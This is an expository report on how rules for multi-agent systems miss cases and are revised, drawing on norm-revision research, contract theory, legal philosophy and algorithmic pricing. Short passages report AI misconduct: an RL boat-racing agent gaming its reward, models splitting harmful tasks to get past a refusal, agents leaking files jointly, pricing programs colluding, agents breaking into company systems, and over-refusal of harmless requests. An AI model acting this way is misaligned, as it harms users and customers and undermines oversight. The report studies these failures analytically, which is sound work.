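# Policies for Multi-Agent Systems: Why the First Version Misses Cases and How to Revise It

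## What a policy for many agents is, and what it means to miss a case

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that choose their own actions and affect one another in a shared environment. The agents may be cars on a motorway, trading programs in a stock market, or software assistants that buy and negotiate for different owners. Someone usually wants a result from the system as a whole, such as few collisions or orderly prices, and writes rules for the agents to get it. The rules are the system's *policy*, and the result is the policy's *objective*. But people write the rules before they have seen all the situations the agents will meet.

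The word "agent" covers many kinds of system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent built on a large language model as a system that runs in a loop: it plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. According to the report, self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops. For the person writing the rules, what happens inside the loop often matters less than the fact that somebody else built it. A highway authority, for example, doesn't build the cars and can't look inside them. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) separates the two jobs: one designer writes the rules of the system, while others, perhaps a different one for each agent, build the agents.

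A policy for many agents cannot just prohibit the outcome its designer wants to avoid. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a car doesn't fully control whether it collides, since collisions also depend on other drivers and on the weather. The designer has to prohibit something the driver does control, such as going too fast or following too closely, and hope that fewer collisions result. The link was even less direct in the researchers' traffic simulations, where the rules concerned speed and following distance but the objective combined carbon dioxide emissions with travel time. In each case, the designer is assuming that a certain behaviour will produce a certain result, and many missed cases are situations where it doesn't.

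In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, "policy" has a different meaning. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) gives the standard definition, a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes. A driver's habits are a policy in that sense, while the highway code is a policy in the governance sense because it comes from outside and binds every driver. Some work uses both kinds. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), each agent picks its actions with its own "LM policy", and a shared list of norms, such as a ban on toxic posts, constrains all the agents. The rest of this report is about policies in the governance sense only.

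In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues use "norm" only for conventions that develop gradually among the members of a group, whereas somebody with recognised authority designs a policy and can bring it into force or withdraw it at any time. They compare policies to the rules of the road, which coordinate traffic but don't plan anyone's route. Many computer scientists also call a single imposed rule a norm, so their papers mostly don't make this distinction.

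### A rule in three parts

Rules can oblige, permit or prohibit. Dell'Anna and colleagues study the *conditional prohibition*, which has three parts: a condition that switches the rule on, a state that the rule forbids while it is on, and a deadline that switches it off. In their running example, a vehicle that enters kilometre 2 of a motorway (the condition) may not drive faster than 70 km/h (the forbidden state) until it reaches kilometre 7 (the deadline).

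To apply the rule, one needs a record of what the vehicle did. A *trace* is such a record, a finite sequence of states s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, where each state lists the facts that hold at that point: position, speed, type of vehicle. Write the rule as (C, P, D) for condition, prohibited state and deadline. A trace violates the rule when there are two positions i ≤ j such that

- C holds at sᵢ,
- P holds at sⱼ, and
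- D holds at no state from sᵢ to sⱼ, both ends included.

A car that does 95 km/h in kilometre 1, slows to 68 at kilometre 2, and reaches 82 at kilometre 4 violates the rule, because the condition held at kilometre 2 and the forbidden speed occurred at kilometre 4, before the deadline. The 95 km/h in kilometre 1 is irrelevant, and one violation counts the same as ten. If the car had stayed at 69 until it reached kilometre 7 and accelerated to 120 there, it would have complied, because the deadline already holds in that state.

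Writing a rule this way forces the designer to be exact, but an exact condition can leave out cases the designer meant to cover. When Dell'Anna and colleagues put their example into symbols, the condition becomes "has reached kilometre 2 and is a car", so a lorry doing 90 at kilometre 4 complies. This hardly matters in an illustration, but on a real road the difference between "vehicle" and "car" could be what makes the rule fail.

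### Preventing a violation and penalising it

A designer can enforce a rule by making violation impossible or by penalizing it. The literature calls the first approach *regimentation*. Examples include a speed limiter in an engine and a trading system that rejects certain orders. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) compares penalties to fines, which leave an agent free to break the rule but take money from it if it does. Penalties can also take other forms. Ye and Steinhardt's agents face removal from the environment, after which they earn nothing.

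*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives an invented example that uses both. On a summer afternoon, an electricity grid's agent asks an office building to cut its demand by 120 kW for two hours. The building's operating agent offers 150 kW, because a larger cut earns a larger payment, and proposes running the cooling system three degrees warmer. Every command must first pass a checking program that contains a thermal model of the building. The model predicts 27.5 °C on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree, so the temperature could reach 28.5 °C. That is above the absolute limit of 28 °C that protects the occupants, so the command does not execute. The operating agent then proposes a two-degree rise with some cooling in advance. This lowers the worst case to 27.9 °C, and the command passes.

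The same building has a carbon budget, which Ghoroghi leaves to audits and later penalties. One afternoon's emissions are small, and the forecast of how dirty the grid's electricity will be is less certain than the thermal model. An overheated room, by contrast, harms people at once, and the checker can predict it within seconds. It seems sensible to prevent violations where the harm is immediate and the check is reliable, and to penalise them elsewhere.

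Feltovich and colleagues want policies to prevent harm in advance wherever possible, so that a buggy or malicious agent cannot do damage. Dell'Anna and colleagues are more cautious about prevention, at least in open systems, where agents come and go and the designer does not know how they work. They argue that prevention restricts these agents more than necessary and achieves the objective only if the rules match it. If a rule permits something harmful, enforcing it perfectly will not prevent that harm.

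### Rules as classifiers: gaps and overreach

Apart from how it is enforced, a rule is a binary classifier that sorts traces into those that comply and those that violate it. Ye and Steinhardt build theirs as a function that returns 0 for a transcript that satisfies the norms and 1 for a transcript that breaks them, with a language model as the judge.

The objective sorts the same traces in its own way. Some journeys serve it and some do not, whatever the rule's verdict on them. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that an evaluator, human or automatic, has labelled each trace "positive" if it contributes to the objective and "negative" if it does not. Putting the two verdicts side by side gives four possibilities, which they illustrate with four traces:

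| Trace | Effect on the objective | Verdict under the rule | Label in Dell'Anna and colleagues | Kind of missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ₁ | serves it | complies | true positive | none |
| γ₂ | harms it | complies | false positive | gap |
| γ₃ | serves it | violates | false negative | overreach |
| γ₄ | harms it | violates | true negative | none |

The rule classifies γ₁ and γ₄ correctly. Trace γ₂ is a *gap*, because the agent followed the rule and the result was still bad. Trace γ₃ is *overreach*, because the rule forbids behaviour that would have served the objective. Dell'Anna and colleagues then show a second rule that classifies all four traces correctly, and their paper is about an algorithm that searches for better rules.

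In the table above, "positive" means "complies", so a false positive is a harmful trace that the rule lets through. In medical testing, and in some other work on rules for AI, a false positive is the opposite, a harmless case that gets flagged. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "false-positive refusals" to mean harmless requests that a model turned down, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Those would be false negatives in the table, so "gap" and "overreach" are clearer labels.

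In trace γ₄, something bad happened, but the agent broke a rule that rightly forbade what it did. An accident alone is therefore not evidence of a missed case. We also have to check whether the agents involved were complying with the policy.

The small examples in the 2018 paper include both kinds of error. Suppose the objective is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on a certain 10 km road, and the rule is a speed limit of 15 km/h. This is a clear case of overreach, because the journey takes 40 minutes at 15 km/h and every driver who obeys the rule defeats its purpose. A limit of 20 km/h would allow a 30-minute journey. Dell'Anna and colleagues also mention a cruder remedy, which is to keep the limit and cut the fine from €10,000 to €5 so that more drivers break it. This works only because the rule relies on a penalty, and if the designer had fitted speed limiters instead, every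 car would take too long.

A 50 km/h limit on the main road of a quiet neighbourhood, meant to keep noise down, can leave a gap. Drivers may obey the limit and then accelerate hard as soon as they leave the road, within earshot of the same houses. The limit permits this, even though it causes the noise the designer wanted to prevent. The paper considers extending the limit to the surrounding streets as one remedy.

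The scheme works most naturally when one can label each trace separately, as with a single car's emissions. This is a significant limitation when there are many agents, because some objectives apply to the traffic as a whole. If a road carries too few cars per hour, there may be no particular journey to blame. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest labelling every trace from the bad period as negative, but they leave such objectives for future work.

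### Conflict and ambiguity

A gap or an overreach is a wrong answer. Sometimes a policy gives no usable answer at all, and this happens in two ways.

In a *conflict*, two rules demand incompatible actions. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives the example of a shop worker who must answer the phone immediately and must also serve customers at the till from ten to eleven. Each rule is reasonable alone, but if the phone rings at half past ten while a customer is waiting, the worker has to violate one of them. The legal theorist Hamner Hill, whose taxonomy appears in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017), thinks this definition is too narrow, because one rule can also defeat the purpose of another when it is possible to obey both. Such cases are real, but checking the outcome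 against the objective reveals them as gaps or overreach, so the narrower definition is enough.

The same kind of conflict arises with language models, which developers often govern with a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's models against the company's published specification as it stood in 2025 and found requests where helping would break the safety rules and refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions".

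An *ambiguity* is a case where competent readers of the same rule reach different answers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm", which one reader may take to mean only physical harm and another to include hurt feelings or a damaged reputation. Such a rule can't be treated as a single classifier, because the same trace can comply under one reading and violate the rule under the other.

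One way to measure a policy's ambiguity is to check how often judges disagree when applying it. A study by He and colleagues asked five language models to judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Zhang and colleagues had three stronger models judge compliance with OpenAI's specification and found an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from poor judging, especially in the study by He and colleagues, which used fairly small open models. But Zhang and colleagues reviewed cases of disagreement themselves and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text, not to oversight or error.

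The four kinds of missed case overlap in practice. An agent whose rules conflict will still do something, and an agent with an ambiguous rule will settle on some reading of it. If the choice turns out badly, an observer who sees only the result may record a gap. The distinction still matters because each kind needs a different *revision*, meaning a change to a rule's content, scope or penalty in response to evidence. A gap is fixed by forbidding more, overreach by forbidding less, a conflict by setting an order of priority or adding an exception, and an ambiguity by using clearer words.

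### Two claims to test

One claim is that a first policy will miss cases. In their 2018 paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues assume something similar, that in many systems no designer can anticipate every state the agents and their environment will reach, and that the objectives keep changing. They don't present this as a finding, so it needs an argument and examples from real systems.

The other claim is that revision improves the policy. It may not, because forbidding more to close a gap can easily create overreach. For example, a limit of 15 km/h could well be someone's response to too many collisions on a road. Feltovich and colleagues wanted policies that change with experience, but admitted that researchers had barely explored how to do this. The claim to test is therefore that revision improves a policy when the evidence is good enough to tell a missed case from disobedience, and when someone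 checks what else the new rule forbids or allows.

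## Why no first set of rules covers every situation

The argument that a first policy will miss cases has three premises:

1. Agents can meet more situations than a designer can list.
2. Words and measurements settle what a rule means only in familiar cases.
3. For some objectives, no rule about what one agent controls matches the objective exactly.

A rule can cover situations nobody thought of. For example, a speed limit of 70 km/h applies to car models that don't exist yet. There are so many possible situations that nobody has checked a policy against most of them, but that alone doesn't mean the policy fails in any. The premises about words and control are reasons to expect mistakes in some of the unchecked situations.

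### More situations than anyone can list

Economists study the same problem in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world, and real contracts rarely come close. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives the usual explanations. The parties may fail to foresee an event or be unable to describe it in advance. They may foresee it but find a term for it too expensive to write. The term may also depend on a fact that the parties know but a court cannot verify.

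Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They could add a clause about rotten peas, but then a court might have to establish, months later, what state the peas were in.

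Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design AI systems are in the same position. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each state and serves the same purpose as a contract. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points scored in the game. The system scored highly by circling around targets on the course without finishing the race. This is a gap as this report uses the term, because the reward allowed behaviour that defeated its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

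The boat race is weak evidence that missed cases are unavoidable, because a more careful designer might have noticed that scoring points is different from finishing a race. The number of possible situations is stronger evidence. If 40 yes-or-no facts could matter to a driver (is it raining, is it dark, is there a lorry ahead), they combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion. Most make no difference to what the driver should do, but nobody can be sure which ones do without checking them.

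Some omissions are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention parties who leave a term open because they expect to know more later or trust a court to fill it in. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) observe that many clauses in commercial contracts are vague because the parties could not agree on them. A committee that writes rules for software agents could easily do the same, and its policy would then fail to cover a case the committee had foreseen.

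People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns reward only for moving boxes across a room with a person paid to do the same job. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the person walks around it even though the contract has no term about vases.

This contrast is less sharp for agents built on language models, which learn many customs from their training text. Such an agent would probably avoid breaking the vase. But *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) argues that the instructions to these models are incomplete contracts too. One of its examples is a requirement of "no harmful bias", since what counts as harmful or as bias depends on the context.

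### Words that fit the familiar cases

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. Hart uses the term *open texture* to describe how the general words in a rule are clear in most ordinary cases but indeterminate in others. Rules of interpretation reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they also use general words.

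Hart thought language was only part of the problem. Suppose a council bans cars from a park, and a child brings an electric toy car. By banning cars, the council decided that peace and quiet mattered more than motorists' convenience, but it didn't decide whether they mattered more than a child's fun, because nobody had raised the question. A more precise definition of "car" wouldn't help, because the council hasn't decided what the rule should achieve in this case.

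Measurements can make the rule less ambiguous but still leave it wrong about some cases. Suppose it bans anything that has a motor and weighs more than 20 kg. Very little ambiguity remains, but the rule now keeps out most powered wheelchairs, which is an overreach, and lets in a 5 kg model aeroplane with a loud petrol engine, which is a gap. Hart warned against freezing the meaning of a rule in this way, because it decides future cases before anyone knows what they are.

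Rules can also go wrong when their wording is clear. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park would apply to a military truck that a group of patriots wanted to mount there as a war memorial. A truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, so Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples. A railway station forbids sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger is undoubtedly asleep, so the rule overreaches without any ambiguity. Schauer also discusses a case where a rule had a gap, *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889). The statute let anyone named in a will inherit, except in cases of fraud, duress or incapacity when the will was made. Those exceptions did not cover Elmer Palmer, who had killed the grandfather whose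 will named him.

If Hart is right, open texture creates less uncertainty than these examples suggest. Schauer explains that Hart introduced the park rule to oppose lawyers who, in Hart's view, saw uncertainty everywhere because they studied mainly difficult appeals. Most visitors to a park bring nothing that raises doubt about whether the rule applies.

Abstract words create more uncertainty about what a rule covers. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's ideas to AI, contrasts concrete words such as "vehicle" with abstractions such as "helpfulness" and "bias". This contrast fits the finding by He and colleagues that judges often disagreed about rules adapted from Claude's constitution. Legal systems reduce the uncertainty through precedent, where each decided case settles the meaning of a phrase for later cases, but a first policy has no decided cases to draw on.

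A designer also cannot rely on a language model to settle every borderline case sensibly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes tests in which models answered yes-or-no questions about whether something falls under a word in a rule. The phrasing of the question affected the leading models' answers less than those of smaller models. The leading models' answers also correlated to some extent with people's, but some were still implausible.

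### Results that no single agent controls

A driver doesn't fully control whether the car collides, so "do not collide" cannot be a rule for one driver alone. It would penalise someone who stops at a red light and gets hit from behind. If the designer adds "unless you could not have avoided it", the rule becomes a duty to take reasonable care, and somebody has to decide afterwards what was reasonable.

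The mathematics of contracts makes the difficulty more precise. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, treat a contract between two agents as a constraint on both agents' behaviour together. Write π₁ and π₂ for the ways in which the two agents choose their actions, and let C equal 1 for a trace that satisfies the contract and 0 for one that does not. The pair complies if

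P(C = 1 | π₁, π₂) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the failure rate that the contract tolerates. The probability depends on π₁ and π₂ together. If C means "no collision", the same careful driving by one person can satisfy the condition beside another careful driver and fail it beside someone who runs red lights. There may also be states, such as a skid on ice, from which no action satisfies the constraint.

Rules that restrict each driver separately often cannot allow every safe combination of actions while forbidding every unsafe one. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and the drivers have no time to signal to each other. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If the policy lets each driver choose a side, one may go left and the other right, and they crash. A "keep left" policy prevents the crash but also forbids both drivers from keeping right, which would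 have been just as safe. No pair of separate rules permits exactly the two safe combinations, so every such policy either permits a crash or forbids a safe combination.

Even where a rule for one agent exists, the designer may be unable to measure the behaviour that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that it is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but much harder to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. They draw on the finding in economics that strong rewards for a measurable task can pull effort away from one that is hard to measure, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. Penalties could have the same effect. A policy that punished late arrival might well make cars less likely to let others merge.

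The premise does not hold for every objective. For example, an agent controls whether it posts a toxic message, so a designer can ban toxic posts. The premise also matters less when one owner programs all the agents. A warehouse owner can plan all the robots' movements together so that no two enter the same square, but a highway authority can't do that with cars. In such cases, the law usually applies a broad standard such as reasonable care, which a later section discusses as a remedy.

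### Do the parties need to foresee events at all?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that unforeseen events need not make a contract worse. They reason that the parties ultimately care about payoffs, meaning how well off each ends up. If the parties can forecast the possible payoffs and their probabilities, they can write a contract about payoffs now and fill in the physical details when the event occurs. Under certain assumptions, they do as well as if they could have described every event in advance. Economists call this the *irrelevance theorem*.

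The parties must then report their payoffs honestly, and Maskin describes a procedure that gives them a reason to. For example, a seller may be developing a product that nobody can describe yet. Once it exists, both sides will know its value to the buyer and its production cost, but a court will not. The contract therefore requires the buyer to announce the value and the seller to announce the cost, and the price rises with both.

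This tempts the buyer to understate the value. Suppose the product is worth 100 to the buyer, who announces 80. The seller can challenge the announcement. The buyer then pays a fine and must choose between buying at 90 and not trading. A buyer who valued the product at 80 would refuse to buy, but this buyer gains 10 by buying, which exposes the lie. To discourage false challenges, a seller whose challenge fails pays a fine twice as large. A similar procedure keeps the seller honest about the cost.

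The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The parties can attach probabilities to their future payoffs.
- Both of them learn afterwards what happened, and the enforcer can check whether a proposed action is feasible.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or else they dislike risk. Otherwise they would rather split a fine between themselves than pay it to an outsider, and the threat would lose its force.
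- The best contract treats two situations alike if they differ only in ways that do not affect anyone's preferences. Maskin and Tirole note that this fails in the standard model of a principal who pays an agent according to results.

That last exception makes the theorem harder to apply to policies, because a designer who penalises agents for bad results closely resembles the principal in the standard model. The forecasting assumption is also demanding, and Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect of real people. He also concedes that facts a court cannot verify still limit what a contract can achieve.

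The theorem applies to a contract with a procedure for settling the details after the event, so even if all its assumptions hold, it doesn't show that a fixed list of rules is enough. Two trading programs might have time to announce values and challenge each other, but two cars approaching a junction do not. Even with enough time, the procedure covers the unforeseen case only because the parties add to the contract once they know what happened. The theorem does refute the cruder argument that an agreement must turn out badly just because nobody could describe the future.

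### Could a capable model list the cases?

An AI model might be able to write the list, since it has far more knowledge than any committee and doesn't tire of the task. The best supporting evidence comes from Arbel and Hoffman, who hid a negotiated term in real contracts, described an event to which the term would apply, and asked people and language models to predict the term. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59%, and language models 88%. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman infer that true gaps in contracts, where the rest of the document gives no guidance, are rarer than scholars suppose.

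This is good evidence that a model can often fill a gap once somebody points to it. But the researchers told the models which event had happened, and every hidden term dealt with something the parties had already thought of. The designer of a first policy has to think of possible events without that help.

Sajja and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts in a simulation where ingredient prices varied, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The models wrote clauses for such events only when prompted, and those clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep. The researchers originally instructed each model only to maximise its own gain, so the experiment probably understates how well a model could find missing cases if that were its only job. Newer models may also do better.

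*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes having an agent search for outcomes that satisfy every clause of a contract but make no sense, and show them to the parties before they sign. In its example, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match, so a booking with the hotel in the wrong city would satisfy it.

A good enough model would surely find many cases that people overlook, but people would still have to decide what they want in each one. A model can identify that the council's rule is unclear about toy cars, for example, but the council still has to choose between letting children play with them and keeping the park quiet. If the model finds ten thousand such cases, the council will decide a few and guess at the rest. The model would also have to predict the behaviour of agents that other people have not built yet.

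### Some missed case, or an important one

Suppose agents under a policy will meet 5,000 kinds of situation that nobody has checked, and the policy has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong in each. The chance that it goes wrong in none of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The numbers are invented and real mistakes are not independent, but a small chance of error in each of many situations can make at least one error almost certain.

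Hart described an exception, an imagined world with a finite number of features, all known in every combination, where rules could provide for everything. Some small systems are like that. A designer can check a policy for noughts and crosses against every position, although finding a perfect rule for a larger closed system can take a formidable amount of computation. For open systems, where new agents and circumstances keep arriving, the argument shows that a first policy will almost certainly miss at least one case.

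This doesn't show that the policy will miss an *important* case. A rule to keep left forbids a safe way of passing, but nobody is worse off for it. Hart notes that it doesn't matter which side of the road a rule prescribes, as long as there is a rule. He also explains that a rule against killing works so well because very few circumstances change our view of the act, and a short list of exceptions, such as self-defence, covers most of them. A speed limit is different, because fast driving can be safe and slow driving can be dangerous, depending on the circumstances.

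How much a missed case matters also depends on how often it arises. In the simulation by Sajja and colleagues, the models left out clauses for bad luck in every environment. In the four environments with little or no randomness, all nine pairings of models still reached contracts that on average benefited both sides. In one of the two environments with high randomness, only three of the nine did, and the researchers attributed this partly to the missing clauses.

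## Why interaction between agents adds further missed cases

A rule that works for each agent alone can still miss cases when agents interact. Each agent's situation includes what the others do, so behaviours combine in more ways than anyone can test, and agents can do harm together even when they all obey the rules. Agents may also change their behaviour in response to a rule, which makes data from before the rule a poor guide. Pricing software is a good example because economists have studied it both in simulations and in a real market.

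### Counting joint behaviours

Suppose an agent has 10 possible behaviours, such as 10 prices it could charge. Six such agents have a million possible joint behaviours. Testing each agent alone takes 60 tests, but none of those tests shows what happens when two agents act at the same time. If each agent acts twice, there are a trillion joint behaviours.

Some systems need much less testing than this. If the six agents are copies of one program and it doesn't matter which copy does what, only 5,005 different combinations remain. Software engineers have a similar problem when only particular combinations of settings trigger a fault. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) mentions one of their methods, *combinatorial interaction testing*. With this method, a tester can cover every pair of behaviours without covering every full combination. The six agents have 1,500 such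 pairs and each run covers 15, so covering them all takes at least 100 runs. Those runs could still miss a failure that depends on three agents, and covering every set of three takes at least 1,000 runs.

The order in which agents act can also matter, and six agents can take turns in 720 different orders. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the output of a group of language models can vary dramatically when the same models take their turns in a different order.

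A designer could avoid the problem by keeping the agents apart, since 60 tests are enough for agents that cannot affect one another, but separation can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that should have worked separately during security evaluations acted together and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

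### Obedient agents, harmful system

A property is *compositional* if a system has it whenever each of its agents does. Never posting toxic messages is compositional, because a group can't post a toxic message unless one of its agents does. Safety in general is not compositional, which *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves by constructing two agents that are safe on every input when they run alone but unsafe when they can send each other numbers.

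*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives the smallest example, with three capabilities, where two together produce the third, which is forbidden. Suppose one office agent can read confidential files but cannot send messages outside the company, while another can send such messages but cannot read the files. If the first can pass notes to the second, they can leak a file together, though neither could alone. The proofs show that such systems exist, but not how common they are.

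Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old, but a better model would also block the road if it kept to its own convention and didn't notice that the other car was following a different one.

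The same report describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a person split harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that does not. On one kind of task, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43%. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) concludes that passing tests alone gives false assurance about how an agent will behave among others.

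Some failures in a group, however, are violations of existing rules rather than missed cases. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports substantially more violations of existing safety rules when several agents work together than when one works alone. Most of the violations involving information were leaks of sensitive data. Part of the increase may come from the comparison itself, because a lone agent cannot break a rule about sharing information with other agents.

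Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

| Failure mode | Agents' aims | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate | Two cars pull over to opposite sides |
| Conflict | Different, but partly shared | They fail to cooperate | Agents overfish a shared lake |
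| Collusion | Competing | They cooperate at others' expense | Sellers keep prices high |

"Conflict" here means a clash between agents, not between rules, as it does elsewhere in this report. The fishing example comes from 2024 simulations by Piatti and colleagues, in which even the most advanced language models kept a shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make these failures more likely:

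- *Information asymmetries:* agents know different things and may deceive one another.
- *Network effects:* a small change in some agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- *Selection pressures:* training or competition favours agents with undesirable traits, such as aggression.
- *Destabilising dynamics:* agents react to one another's reactions, as trading programs did in the American stock-market crash of May 2010.
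- *Commitment and trust:* agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss bargains that would benefit everyone.
- *Emergent agency:* a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- *Multi-agent security:* agents give attackers new targets and new ways to attack.

The failure modes can require opposite remedies, so a rule that closes one gap may create another. For example, letting agents exchange messages would help the two cars, but it could also help sellers fix prices.

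### Prices that rise without an agreement

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms each let a learning program set the price. In every period, each program simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program could base its choice on both firms' prices from the previous period. The programs could not send messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

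They used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the long-run profit from charging price a when the last pair of prices was s. After every period it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets the speed of learning and δ the weight on future profit. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. A session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

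They measured the result as a *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm at the end, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit if the firms acted as one monopolist. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across the settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. Each extra firm also multiplies the size of the table by 15, from 3,375 entries to about 50,000 and then to over 750,000, which makes learning harder. When three firms' programs experimented more to make up for this, the gain rose to nearly 75%.

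High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might charge too much by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. This response made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Programs with no memory of past prices could not respond this way, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level.

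Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, which could mean years in a real shop, and the competing programs were all of the same type. Differences between agents may make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that agents built on language models have more trouble keeping prices high when some are less patient than others, because impatient agents have more reason to undercut. But *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up the markets for several products without communicating directly.

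The best evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

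Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. So the software probably weakened competition, although the margins don't show whether the programs were responding to price cuts as they did in the simulations.

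A ban on agreements to fix prices may not cover this conduct. According to Calvano and colleagues, competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. If two managers agree to raise prices and use software to do it, they break such a ban. But if each independently buys a program that learns to keep prices high, there may be no agreement. The ban then has a gap, because the firms comply with it and customers still pay more.

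This gap is hard to close without also prohibiting legitimate pricing. A ban on high prices, for example, would also penalise a seller whose costs had risen. A ban on reacting to competitors' prices would prevent this kind of collusion, but it would also stop a shop from matching a rival's discount.

### When agents respond to the rule

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. This is *Goodhart's law*, which people often simplify to say that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

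Suppose an authority penalises identical prices because colluding sellers often charge them. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the two programs settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on two different constant prices, with almost the same average profit gain (85.5% compared with 86.6%). Nobody tested such a penalty, but programs that learned under it could probably move to slightly different prices and keep most of the profit. The authority would then see fewer identical prices, while customers paid about as much as before.

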